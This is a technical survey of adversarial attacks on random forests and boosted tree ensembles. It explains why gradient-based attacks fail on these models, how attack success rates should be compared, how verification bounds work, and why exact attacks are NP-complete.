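# Adversarial examples for random forests: how attack ideas from neural networks carry over, and what success-rate comparisons show

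## Random forests and the adversarial attacks first built for neural networks

A random forest is a machine-learning model that classifies an input by a vote among many decision trees. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. Most research on adversarial examples concerns neural networks that recognize images, and the best-known methods for finding these examples follow the network's gradient, which measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. A forest has no useful gradient, so attacks on forests can have the same aims as attacks on networks but must use other methods.

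Random forests are a standard choice for tabular data, where each input is a row of named columns such as a payment amount, an applicant's income or the number of bytes in a network connection. They are typically used to flag fraud, score credit and detect intrusions, and in all of these tasks somebody may profit from getting a particular row misclassified. In *XGBoost*, Chen and Guestrin (2016) presented a software package for boosted trees, a close relative of random forests. They reported that of the 29 winning entries described on the competition site Kaggle's blog in 2015, 17 used XGBoost and 11 used deep neural networks. That count is old and covers competitions rather than industry, but *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* (Castiglione, Ding and colleagues, 2022) also describes tree models as common in industry because they need little computation and have readable decision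 rules.

### How a forest reaches its answer

A decision tree passes an input through a series of threshold tests, starting at the top node, called the root. Each internal node compares one feature (one column of the input row) with a fixed threshold and sends the input left if the value is at or below the threshold and right otherwise. The path ends at a leaf, whose stored value is the tree's output.

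A toy decision tree classifies card payments using two tests. The root tests whether the amount is at most 200 dollars, and if so, the payment reaches a leaf marked "legitimate". Larger payments go to a second node, which tests whether the account is at most 30 days old. Payments from these newer accounts reach a "fraud" leaf, and the rest reach another "legitimate" leaf. The tree therefore classifies a payment of 205 dollars from a 12-day-old account as fraud.

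*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) describes the method that most people now mean by the name. Each tree is trained on a random sample drawn with replacement from the original training set, which leaves out about a third of the examples. At each node, the algorithm considers only a small random group of features for the split, and it does not prune the tree. Each tree casts one vote, and the forest predicts the class with the most votes, though some implementations average class probabilities instead. The randomness keeps the trees from all making the same mistakes. Breiman proved that the forest's error is at most $\bar\rho(1-s^2)/s^2$, where $s$ measures how good the individual trees are and $\bar\rho$ how strongly they are correlated. On a letter-recognition dataset, an individual tree was wrong on an estimated 19.8% of inputs and the forest on 3.5%.

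Gradient-boosted trees (GBDT) combine their trees differently. Each leaf holds a number, and the model adds up the numbers from all $K$ trees:

$$\hat y = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)$$

Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence. At each step, as Chen and Guestrin describe it, the algorithm adds the tree that most reduces the loss of the sum so far plus a penalty for complexity. The loss is a number that grows as the predictions get worse. The "gradient" in the name is the slope of the loss with respect to the model's current prediction, and it guides training. An attacker needs the slope with respect to the input, which boosting does not supply. After training, a boosted model and a random forest look much alike to an attacker, since both combine the values of the leaves that an input reaches. The term "tree ensemble" covers both.

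### Adversarial examples, norms and access

Spammers were already attacking classifiers by 2004, adding harmless words to their messages to get past linear spam filters. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) drew attention to similar weaknesses in neural networks. It showed that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it, and that the same change could make a second network trained on different data misclassify it too.

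Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, note that models misclassify adversarial examples far more often than noisy inputs, even when the noise is much larger. Breiman's claim that forests are relatively robust to outliers and noise is therefore little evidence of how well they cope with an adversary.

Write $x$ for the original input and $\delta$ for the perturbation, the change made to it. If the model classifies $x$ correctly and $x+\delta$ wrongly, and $\delta$ is small, then $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example. "Small" needs a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into a single size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula:

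$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p=1$ gives L1, the sum of the absolute changes, and $p=2$ gives L2, the straight-line distance. L∞ is the largest single change, and L0 counts the features that changed. If an attacker raises one feature by 3, lowers another by 4 and leaves the rest alone, the perturbation measures 2 in L0, 7 in L1, 5 in L2 and 4 in L∞.

The choice of norm determines how an attacker may change an input. An L∞ limit allows small changes to every feature at once, while an L0 limit allows large changes to a few. Carlini and Wagner caution that no norm perfectly captures what people see as similar images. Norms are also hard to apply to tabular data because units such as years and dollars share no natural scale, and Castiglione and colleagues warn that using a single tolerance for columns with different distributions can mislead.

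Some attacks work within a budget $\varepsilon$, the largest perturbation they may use, and either succeed or fail; the share of inputs on which they succeed is the success rate. Others look for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, write this minimal perturbation for a model $f$ as

$$r^* = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$$

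An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts the specific wrong class the attacker chose. The two are equivalent when there are only two classes, as in most fraud detection.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the whole model, which for a forest means every tree, threshold and leaf value. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. A black-box attack is score-based if the outputs include class scores, such as "82% fraud", and hard-label if they contain only the predicted class. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on another model and tries them on the target, hoping that both models make the same mistakes.

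### Attacks that follow the gradient

A neural network passes its input through layers of weighted sums and simple functions. A small change to one input feature, such as a pixel, changes the loss $J$ slightly, at a rate that backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, can compute. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ collects these rates for all the features. An attacker who wants a wrong answer moves the input in a direction that raises the loss.

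Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Here $y$ is the correct class. Every feature moves by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down. They argue that so crude a step works because networks behave almost linearly. In a linear model with $n$ features and weights of average size $m$, the step shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of features even though each feature still moves by only $\varepsilon$. On the MNIST handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the method raised the error rate of a shallow linear-type classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger network to 89.4%.

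One large step can overshoot. The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin and colleagues takes many small ones of size $\alpha$ and after each clips the result so that it stays within the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) has the same form:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^t, y))\big)$$

The symbol $\Pi$ stands for projection, which moves a point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ budget, this is the same as clipping. In practice, PGD adds random starting points. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher losses. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation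 Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defenses. However, the conjecture rests on experiments with networks and does not carry over to a model without a usable gradient.

FGSM, BIM and PGD spend a budget. DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, tries to approximate the minimal perturbation. For two classes separated by the sign of a score $f$, it treats the score as a flat slope around the current point $x_i$ and jumps to where that slope would reach zero:

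$$r_i = -\frac{f(x_i)}{\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x_i)$$

It then recomputes the slope and repeats until the class changes. The method isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, but its perturbations were about five times smaller than FGSM's on average.

Carlini and Wagner instead minimize size and failure together:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot g(x+\delta)$$

The function $g$ is zero or negative exactly when the model outputs the class the attacker wants, and a binary search sets the weight $c$. The attack succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Adversarial examples still existed for the distilled networks, but the earlier attacks had failed to find them. A forest that appears to resist an attack designed for networks may likewise have adversarial examples that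 the attack misses.

### Attacks that only ask for answers

An attacker who cannot read the model can still estimate a gradient from its scores. *ZOO* (2017) does so one feature at a time, by comparing the loss $F$ on either side of the current value:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{F(x + h e_i) - F(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $h$ is a small step and $e_i$ is the unit vector for feature $i$. A Carlini and Wagner-style attack then uses these estimates. On neural networks, its results were close to those of the white-box original, but it needed more iterations.

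Testing every pixel separately takes a great many queries. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) cuts the number with natural evolution strategies (NES), which change all the features at once in $n$ random directions $u_i$ and weight each direction by the loss found there:

$$\nabla F \approx \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\,F(x + \sigma u_i)$$

The number $\sigma$ sets how far from $x$ the samples lie.

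Hard-label attacks use only the model's predicted labels, without scores. According to Zhang and colleagues, they usually start from an input that the model already misclassifies, however far it is from the original, and shrink the perturbation while moving along the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. HopSkipJump uses a binary search to reach the boundary, samples labels at random points nearby to estimate which direction leads to the wrong class, then takes a step and searches again. Sign-OPT looks for the direction from $x$ in which the boundary is closest, using a single query to check whether a slight change of direction brings the boundary nearer.

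### What goes wrong on a forest

In the earlier example of a 205-dollar payment, lowering the amount to 204, 203 or 201 dollars leaves the toy tree's output unchanged, but at 200 dollars the output jumps from "fraud" to "legitimate". The slope with respect to the amount is zero on both sides of the threshold and undefined at the threshold. A forest has the same problem, because a sum or average of step functions is also a step function. The thresholds of all the trees together divide the input space into boxes, and the forest's output is constant inside each box, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The table shows the results of substituting this zero into the formulas above.

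| Attack | Access | Needs the model's gradient? | On an unmodified forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | white-box | yes | The step is zero |
| BIM, PGD | white-box | yes | The input stays at its starting point; only PGD's random start moves it |
| DeepFool | white-box | yes | The formula divides by zero |
| Carlini and Wagner | white-box | yes | Only the size term has a slope, and it pulls the perturbation back to nothing |
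| ZOO | score-based | no, estimates it | The estimate is zero unless a threshold lies within the small step $h$ |
| NES | score-based | no, estimates it | The estimate reflects only the thresholds that the random samples cross |
| HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT | hard-label | no | They run, but a jagged boundary can trap them |

Carlini and Wagner encountered a smaller version of this problem with neural networks. In one variant of their attack, a pixel could drift into a flat region where its derivative was zero, so gradient descent would not move it back even when doing so would help. They could remove these flat regions by rewriting the problem in terms of a different variable. That would not work for a forest, because the model itself is flat.

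A forest can still be attacked even though its gradient is zero. In the toy example, the fraudster gets the payment through by taking only five dollars off it. Being far from linear may not protect a forest either. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the vulnerability of networks to their linearity, but they also found that averaging several models did little to reduce it, and a forest works mainly by averaging its trees. A real forest may have hundreds of trees, and crossing one threshold may flip only a few votes, so the attacker has to work out which thresholds to cross together, and in which direction, without a gradient to help locate them.

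## How success is measured and when two attacks can be compared

Researchers have several methods for choosing which thresholds to cross, and usually rank them by success rate or by the size of the change they need. The two measures can give opposite rankings, and both depend on settings that differ between papers.

### Success rate, adversarial accuracy and perturbation size

The success rate at budget $\varepsilon$ has a counterpart on the defender's side, adversarial accuracy, which is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, connect the two:

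$$\eta(\varepsilon) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{AdvAcc}(\varepsilon)}{\mathrm{Acc}}$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the model's accuracy without any attack. Suppose a forest classifies 90 of 100 test inputs correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 27 of those 90. Adversarial accuracy is then 63%, and the success rate is $1 - 0.63/0.90$, or 30%. Dividing by $\mathrm{Acc}$ excludes the ten inputs that the forest misclassified before the attack.

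The formula can also be used to choose the budget. Gerlach and colleagues remark that, as far as they know, earlier work on trees picked a budget for each dataset arbitrarily. Their algorithm fixes the success rate at 10% and searches for the $\varepsilon$ that produces it. It trains an ordinary random forest, starts with a guessed budget, uses an exact solver to find which test inputs have an adversarial example within that distance, and adjusts the budget until the rate is close to 10%. This gave L∞ budgets of 0.06 on a German credit dataset, 0.0033 on a census income dataset and about 0.00015 on a payment-fraud dataset. A uniform budget of 0.01 would be a sixth of the first and about 65 times the last. The 10% target, which they kept low because detectors are likely to flag large perturbations, is still a judgment call, but it is the same for every dataset.

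For attacks that minimize the perturbation, papers often report the average perturbation size instead of a success rate. This average is only meaningful if the attack returns an adversarial example for every input. If an attack fails on the hard inputs and the average covers only the rest, it will look better than an attack that succeeds on all of them.

The fullest description is a curve of success against budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, who study neural networks, write the complementary curve, the share of inputs that survive, as

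$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[d(x) > \varepsilon\big]$$

where $D$ is the test set, $d(x)$ is the size of the perturbation found for input $x$, and the bracket counts 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Inputs that the model already misclassifies have $d(x)=0$, so $\rho(0)$ is the ordinary accuracy and the success rate is $1-\rho(\varepsilon)/\rho(0)$. An attack that minimizes the perturbation yields the whole curve in one run, while an attack with a fixed budget has to run again for each point.

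### Two attacks on five inputs

Suppose a forest classifies five inputs correctly. Attack A finds perturbations of .02, .03, .04, .30 and .30 for them, and attack B finds .08, .08, .09, .09 and .10.

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate at ε = .05 | 60% | 0% | A |
| Success rate at ε = .10 | 60% | 100% | B |
| Average perturbation | .138 | .088 | B |
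| Median perturbation | .04 | .09 | A |

B would look useless in a test at .05 alone and worth recommending in a test at .10 alone. The average favors B because A's two bad results greatly raise A's average, though their size doesn't affect its median. If A had reported failure on its last two inputs and averaged over the other three, its average would have been .03.

Averaging over the curve does not remove the problem. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, use a robustness index, the model's average accuracy under attack over all budgets up to a maximum:

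$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

A lower index means a stronger attack. With a maximum of .10, the index for the five inputs is .58 under attack A and .88 under attack B, so A ranks as stronger. With a maximum of .30, the index is .46 under A and .29 under B, so B ranks as stronger. The ranking reverses at a maximum of .175. Rajhans and Khawarev therefore warn that their index is comparable only between studies that use the same maximum.

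Curves measured on real models also cross. Scionis and colleagues examined how the ranking of image classifiers against a standard set of attacks changes when the budget differs from the customary value. On one dataset, 17 defended models moved at least five places under L2, and on another, all ten models moved at least two places under L∞. These rankings compare models rather than attacks, but they change for the same reason as in the table above.

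One remedy is to keep the smallest successful perturbation that any attack finds for each input. If the two lists above give the inputs in the same order, combining A and B gives .02, .03, .04, .09 and .10, which succeeds on 60% of inputs at .05 and on all of them at .10. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, builds such a combined attack and scores each attack by how far its curve lies from the combined one, with the same query limit for all. In the version that Scionis and colleagues use, a perfect score is 1, and A would score .95 and B .27. This standard is too easy to meet if all the attacks in the pool are weak. For tree ensembles, a better standard is the true minimum perturbation, where an exact solver can compute it. Zhang and colleagues divide the average perturbation that their attack finds by this minimum, so a ratio of 1 is the best possible.

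### Why an attack gives only one side of the answer

Anyone can check an adversarial example by running the model on it. A failed search is only weak evidence that none exists, so the success rate is a lower bound on the share of inputs that are vulnerable at a given perturbation budget. For example, early attacks on defensive distillation failed on inputs where later attacks succeeded. When an attack does succeed, the size of the perturbation it finds is an upper bound on the minimal size for that input.

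Robustness verification works from the opposite side, by proving that no adversarial example lies within some distance of an input. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, set out the relation for tree ensembles. If an attack finds a perturbation of size $\bar r$ and a verifier proves the input safe up to $\underline r$, then

$$\underline r \le r^* \le \bar r$$

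An attack and a verifier together bound the true success rate, meaning the share of inputs that can be flipped within a given budget. Suppose that, out of 100 correctly classified inputs, an attack flips 40 and a verifier proves 45 safe at the same budget. The remaining 15 are undecided, so the true rate lies between 40%, if all 15 are safe, and 55%, if none are.

Fast verifiers leave inputs undecided because they take shortcuts. The one in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) considers each tree separately. With $y = \pm 1$ for the correct class and $f_t$ for the output of tree $t$, it relies on the inequality

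$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \sum_t y f_t(x+\delta) \;\ge\; \sum_t \min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} y f_t(x+\delta)$$

The left side is the worst total an attacker can achieve with a single perturbation. The right side lets the attacker choose a different perturbation for every tree, which makes it easy to compute but too pessimistic. For example, suppose an attacker can change a payment of 205 dollars by up to 10 dollars. One tree switches to the wrong class at 200 dollars or less, and another switches above 210. The attacker can fool either tree, but no single amount fools both. If the right side is positive, the input is safe. Otherwise the input may or may not be vulnerable, and counting every such input as vulnerable gives an upper bound on the vulnerable share.

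The gap between the smallest perturbation an attack finds and the lower bound a verifier proves can be small or very large. Chen and colleagues measured both on boosted trees, with features scaled to run from 0 to 1, and also computed the exact minimum. On a breast-cancer dataset, a hard-label attack found L∞ perturbations averaging .221, while the exact minimum averaged .210 and the verifier's bound was .208. On a web-spam dataset, the three figures were .027, .00076 and .0005, so the attack's result alone would have overstated the model's robustness by a factor of about 35.

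An attack and a verifier sometimes reach matching bounds for an input, which settles how robust the model is on that input. Only an exact method, such as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), is sure to close the gap between the bounds, given enough time. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, ran a MILP against a random forest that detects malicious network traffic. At the largest budget, some traffic records remained undecided because the solver either reached its time limit or returned a solution that did not fool the actual model. The forest therefore still detected between 98.8% and 99.3% of attacks. Zaro describes the figures from the ordinary attacks in the same study as a worst case over the attacks tried, "not a certified bound".

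### What has to match

Before setting two papers' success rates side by side, a reader should check that the papers agree on:

- the norm;
- the scaling of the features;
- the attacker's access to the model;
- the inputs in the denominator;
- the limit on queries or running time;
- the number of starting points;
- the depth and accuracy of the forest.

Both papers should also report what random noise does at the same budget.

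A perturbation's L∞ size is never larger than its L2 size, which is never larger than its L1 size, so the same $\varepsilon$ gives an attacker the most freedom under L∞. For one boosted model trained on handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues report exact minimal perturbations averaging .014 in L∞, .043 in L2 and .207 in L1.

Scaling can change the meaning of a budget even more. Zhang and colleagues scale every feature to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.3 is 30% of the feature's range. Rajhans and Khawarev measure features in standard deviations, so the same number means 0.3 standard deviations. If payments range from 0 to 10,000 dollars with a standard deviation of 500, an attack can change a payment by 3,000 dollars under the first scaling and by 150 dollars under the second. Zaro standardizes the features after taking logarithms, so adding a fixed amount to a scaled feature multiplies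 its original value. With a budget of 0.2, an attack can roughly double a typical feature, and with 0.5 it can multiply the feature by about five.

A low success rate is weaker evidence of robustness when the attacker had limited access to the model. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) tests its random forest only with transfer attacks, computed with FGSM and PGD on a neural network. If those attacks fail, the forest may be robust, or it may just make different mistakes from the network. A white-box attack on the same forest could have a very different success rate.

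An attack's success rate depends on which inputs are counted. In the example of 100 test inputs, the attack that flips 27 has a success rate of 30% among correctly classified inputs, 27% among all inputs, and 37% if the forest's ten original errors count as successes. Gerlach and colleagues define adversarial accuracy as the share of inputs whose prediction stays the same, which taken literally would include wrong predictions that stay wrong. Security studies often count only malicious inputs, since nobody needs to disguise harmless ones. Zaro does this, and sets the alarm threshold so that about 1% of harmless traffic triggers it. Tolerating fewer false alarms would require a higher threshold, which malicious traffic could get under with smaller changes.

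The number of inputs also affects how precisely success rates can be compared. Rajhans and Khawarev tested HopSkipJump on 120 inputs and their other black-box attacks on 300. For a success rate near 50%, random sampling alone gives a 95% margin of error of about nine percentage points with 120 inputs and six with 300, so small differences between those attacks may be due to chance.

Effort is harder to equalize. On a phishing dataset with 48 features, the same study gave ZOO 980 queries per input at each budget and gave Square Attack, a score-based random search, 150. Square Attack was still far stronger. The robustness index of a boosted model was .98 under ZOO and .36 under Square Attack. Matching the query counts would not have made ZOO competitive, because its gradient estimates are mostly zero on such a model, and a paper that used ZOO alone would have reported a nearly invulnerable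 classifier. Query counts are also a poor measure of effort for white-box attacks, which read the trees directly. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare running times, although these depend on the hardware and on the quality of each attack's code.

Many attacks start from a random point and can get stuck, so it helps to run them repeatedly and keep the best result. If one start has a 10% chance of succeeding on an input, at least one of twenty independent starts has an 88% chance. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave their own attack twenty starts and HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT one each, which would be unfair on its own. They also ran the attacks with equal numbers of starts, from 1 to 40, and theirs still found small perturbations much faster.

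Finally, the forests being attacked have to be similar. On the larger and more complex datasets, Gerlach and colleagues found that attacks on deeper forests usually needed a smaller budget to reach the same 10% success rate, while adding trees had little effect beyond a certain number. Rajhans and Khawarev used forests of depth 12 on two datasets and depth 8 on two others, so differences between those pairs of datasets may partly reflect depth. The forests' accuracy also matters, because a useless model can be perfectly robust. For example, no attack can change the output of a classifier that labels every payment "legitimate", so the success rate against it is zero at any budget.

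Random noise is the baseline for judging an attack's success rate. If random changes of size $\varepsilon$ already fool a model on 40% of inputs, an attack that reaches 45% adds little. Zaro moved every feature that an attacker could control up or down at random by the full budget, and compared the result with a score-based attack. At the largest budget, a neural network still detected 96.7% of malicious traffic under the random changes but only 18.7% under the attack, so nearly all of the drop in detection came from the choice of direction. The random forest detected 100% under the random changes and 99.8% under the attack.

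## What the structure of a forest implies for an attacker

A forest's output depends only on which side of each threshold an input falls. An attacker who can read the trees can therefore search a finite list of regions instead of infinitely many inputs. The list is usually far too long to check in full, and nobody knows an efficient search method for the worst case. However, trained forests are usually much easier to attack than the worst case.

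### Boxes and leaf tuples

Each test on the way to a leaf restricts one feature to one side of a threshold. The inputs that reach the leaf therefore form a box, with one interval per feature, some of them unbounded. In the toy tree for card payments, the box for the "fraud" leaf contains every payment above 200 dollars from an account at most 30 days old.

In a forest, an input reaches one leaf in every tree, and the list of those leaves is its leaf tuple. Inputs with the same leaf tuple lie in the overlap of those leaves' boxes, which is also a box because the overlap of two intervals is an interval.

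A forest of three trees and two features shows how this works. The majority decides.

- Tree A votes 1 if $x_1 \ge 4$.
- Tree B votes 1 if $x_2 \ge 6$.
- Tree C votes 1 if $x_1 \ge 4.8$ and $x_2 \ge 3$.

The input (3, 5) gets no votes for class 1. The gradient there is zero, since no vote changes until $x_1$ reaches 4 or $x_2$ reaches 6. Trees A and B have two leaves each, and tree C has three if it tests $x_1$ first, so there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 leaf tuples. An input can reach only seven of them. For example, no input can get a 0 from tree A, which requires $x_1 < 4$, and a 1 from tree C, which requires $x_1 \ge 4.8$.

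To tell the possible tuples from the impossible ones, it is enough to compare leaves two at a time. Chen and colleagues proved that an input can reach a set of leaves together exactly when every two of their boxes overlap. Consider a single feature first, and let leaf $k$ allow the interval $(l_k, r_k]$. Take the interval that starts last. Every other interval overlaps it, so every other interval must end after that starting point. The values just above it then belong to all the intervals:

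$$\bigcap_k (l_k, r_k] = \big(\max_k l_k,\ \min_k r_k\big] \neq \varnothing$$

The same argument works for each of the other features. A box constrains each feature separately, so choosing a shared value for each feature gives a point that lies in every box. For most shapes, overlap between every pair doesn't guarantee a point common to all of them. For example, any two sides of a triangle meet, but no point lies on all three.

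For a forest of 100 trees, checking a leaf tuple (one leaf from each tree) takes at most 4,950 comparisons between pairs of boxes. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) represents the leaves as nodes in a graph and connects any two whose boxes overlap. Each possible output of the ensemble corresponds to a set of leaves, one from each tree, that are all connected to each other.

### The nearest point of a box

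Once an attacker has picked a box, finding its closest point to the input $x$ is easy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, give the rule for a box that runs from $l_i$ to $u_i$ in feature $i$:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } l_i \le x_i \le u_i \\ l_i & \text{if } x_i < l_i \\ u_i & \text{if } x_i > u_i \end{cases}$$

A feature already inside its interval stays where it is, and any other feature moves to the nearer end. The resulting point is the nearest one in the box under every norm, because moving a feature further than necessary never makes a perturbation smaller. The norm does affect which box is nearest. In the three-tree forest, three boxes belong to class 1, and their distances from (3, 5) are as follows.

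| Votes for class 1 | Box | Nearest point | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $4 \le x_1 < 4.8$, $x_2 \ge 6$ | (4, 6) | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| A and C | $x_1 \ge 4.8$, $3 \le x_2 < 6$ | (4.8, 5) | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| A, B and C | $x_1 \ge 4.8$, $x_2 \ge 6$ | (4.8, 6) | 2 | 2.8 | 2.06 | 1.8 |

The nearest class-1 point under L2 and L∞ is (4, 6), which takes two small changes. Under L0 and L1 it is (4.8, 5), which takes one larger change. Neither small change works alone, since (4, 5) and (3, 6) get only one vote each. An attacker who changed one feature at a time would therefore miss (4, 6) and find (4.8, 5) instead, which is 27% further away in L2.

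These nearest points lie exactly on thresholds because the trees test for "at least". If tree A tested $x_1 > 4$ instead, the attacker would have to go slightly past 4, and there would be no smallest change, since a smaller one would always work. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) handles this by adding a margin of 0.0001 in its software for computing minimal perturbations.

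The minimal perturbation of a forest is thus the distance to the nearest box with a different prediction:

$$r^* = \min_{C} \ \mathrm{dist}_p(C, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C \text{ is possible and } f(C) \neq f(x)$$

Here $C$ is a leaf tuple and $f(C)$ is the forest's prediction in that tuple's box. The search is difficult because $K$ trees with $n$ leaves each can have up to $n^K$ tuples. For a modest forest of 100 trees with eight leaves each, that limit is about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

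Chen and colleagues add a second limit, which depends on the number of features $d$. An exact search takes time on the order of $n^K$ or $(2Kn)^d$, whichever is smaller. For the same 100 trees and only two features, the second expression is about 2.6 million, which a computer can handle easily. With 30 features, it is larger than the first.

### Why finding an adversarial example is NP-complete

A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for every problem in the class. The P versus NP question is whether such an algorithm exists.

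The standard example of an NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. Its input is a list of clauses such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$", each joining three variables or their negations with "or". The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding an adversarial example for a tree ensemble is NP-complete. Their proof turns any 3-SAT problem into an ensemble.

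1. Each variable becomes a feature. A value above 0.5 means "true", and any other value means "false".
2. Each clause becomes a tree that tests the clause's three variables one after another. As soon as a test makes the clause true, the path ends in a leaf worth +1.
3. Only one path makes the clause false, and it ends in a leaf worth $-m$.
4. The ensemble adds up the leaf values and predicts class 1 if the total is positive.

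In their example, the clause is "$x_0$ or not $x_1$ or $x_2$" and the problem has 13 clauses. The tree returns −13 if $x_0$ is false, $x_1$ is true and $x_2$ is false, and returns +1 in every other case. If an assignment makes all 13 clauses true, the total is +13. If even one clause is false, its tree outvotes all the others, and the total is at most −13 + 12 = −1. In general,

$$f(x) = m \ \text{ if every clause is true,} \qquad f(x) \le -m + (m-1) = -1 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

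An input with a positive total is therefore a solution to the 3-SAT problem, and every solution gives such an input. Checking a proposed input only requires running the ensemble, so the problem is in NP. Deciding whether any input gets a positive total is thus NP-complete even with no limit on distance, so finding the nearest one is at least as hard under any norm.

A leaf worth $-m$ looks more like part of a boosted model than of a random forest, where every tree has an equal vote. But the proof also works with equal votes if each clause tree votes 1 when its clause is true and 0 when it is false, and we add $m-1$ trees that always vote 0. A majority of the $2m-1$ votes is $m$, so class 1 wins only if every clause is true.

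### Ensembles that are easy to solve exactly

For some simpler models, fast algorithms can decide exactly whether an adversarial example exists within a given budget. The table, based on the summary by Wang and colleagues, shows how the difficulty of this problem depends on the model and the norm.

| Model | L∞ | L0 | L1 or L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | linear time | linear time | linear time |
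| Sum of one-split trees | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Sum of deeper trees | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

A single tree is easy to attack because each leaf covers one box of inputs. The attacker measures the distance from the original input to every box with a different label and picks the nearest. Chen and colleagues do this in a single pass through the tree, updating the distance at each node, so the time is proportional to the number of nodes.

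In a sum of one-split trees, also known as decision stumps, each tree looks at only one feature. An L∞ budget lets every feature move by up to $\varepsilon$ whatever the others do, so the attacker can choose the worst value for each feature separately. With $S_k$ for the trees that test feature $k$ and $y = \pm 1$ for the correct class, *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* writes this as

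$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y F(x+\delta) = \sum_{k=1}^{d}\ \min_{|\delta_k| \le \varepsilon}\ \sum_{s \in S_k} y f_s(x_k + \delta_k)$$

This calculation is exact, unlike the same paper's tree-by-tree bound for deeper trees, because it analyzes trees that share a feature together. For $T$ trees, sorting the thresholds and adding up the outputs takes time on the order of $T \log T$.

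L0 is also easy for one-split trees. The attacker calculates how far changing each feature freely can lower the score, then changes the features with the largest drops. Under L1 or L2, the features share a single budget, and Wang and colleagues showed that dividing it up is as hard as the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Each threshold crossing is like an item whose weight depends on the distance to the threshold and whose value is the drop in the score.

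Suppose the score is 9 and the attacker wants to bring it below zero with an L1 budget of 10. Three thresholds are nearby, each on a different feature. The first is 6 units away, and crossing it lowers the score by 8. The other two are each 5 units away, and crossing either lowers the score by 5. The first threshold gives the largest drop per unit, but crossing it leaves only 4 units, too few to cross another, so the score stays at 1. Crossing the other two uses the whole budget and brings the score to −1. With an L∞ budget of 6, the attacker could cross all three and wouldn't have to choose among them.

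*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) shows that checking robustness is still NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP) for "large-spread" ensembles, in which different trees' thresholds on the same feature are so far apart that one permitted change cannot affect two trees through that feature. This holds under $L_0$, $L_1$, $L_2$ and every other $L_p$ norm with a finite whole-number $p$. The paper also gives knapsack-style algorithms for these cases, which are fast as long as the numbers involved are not too large.

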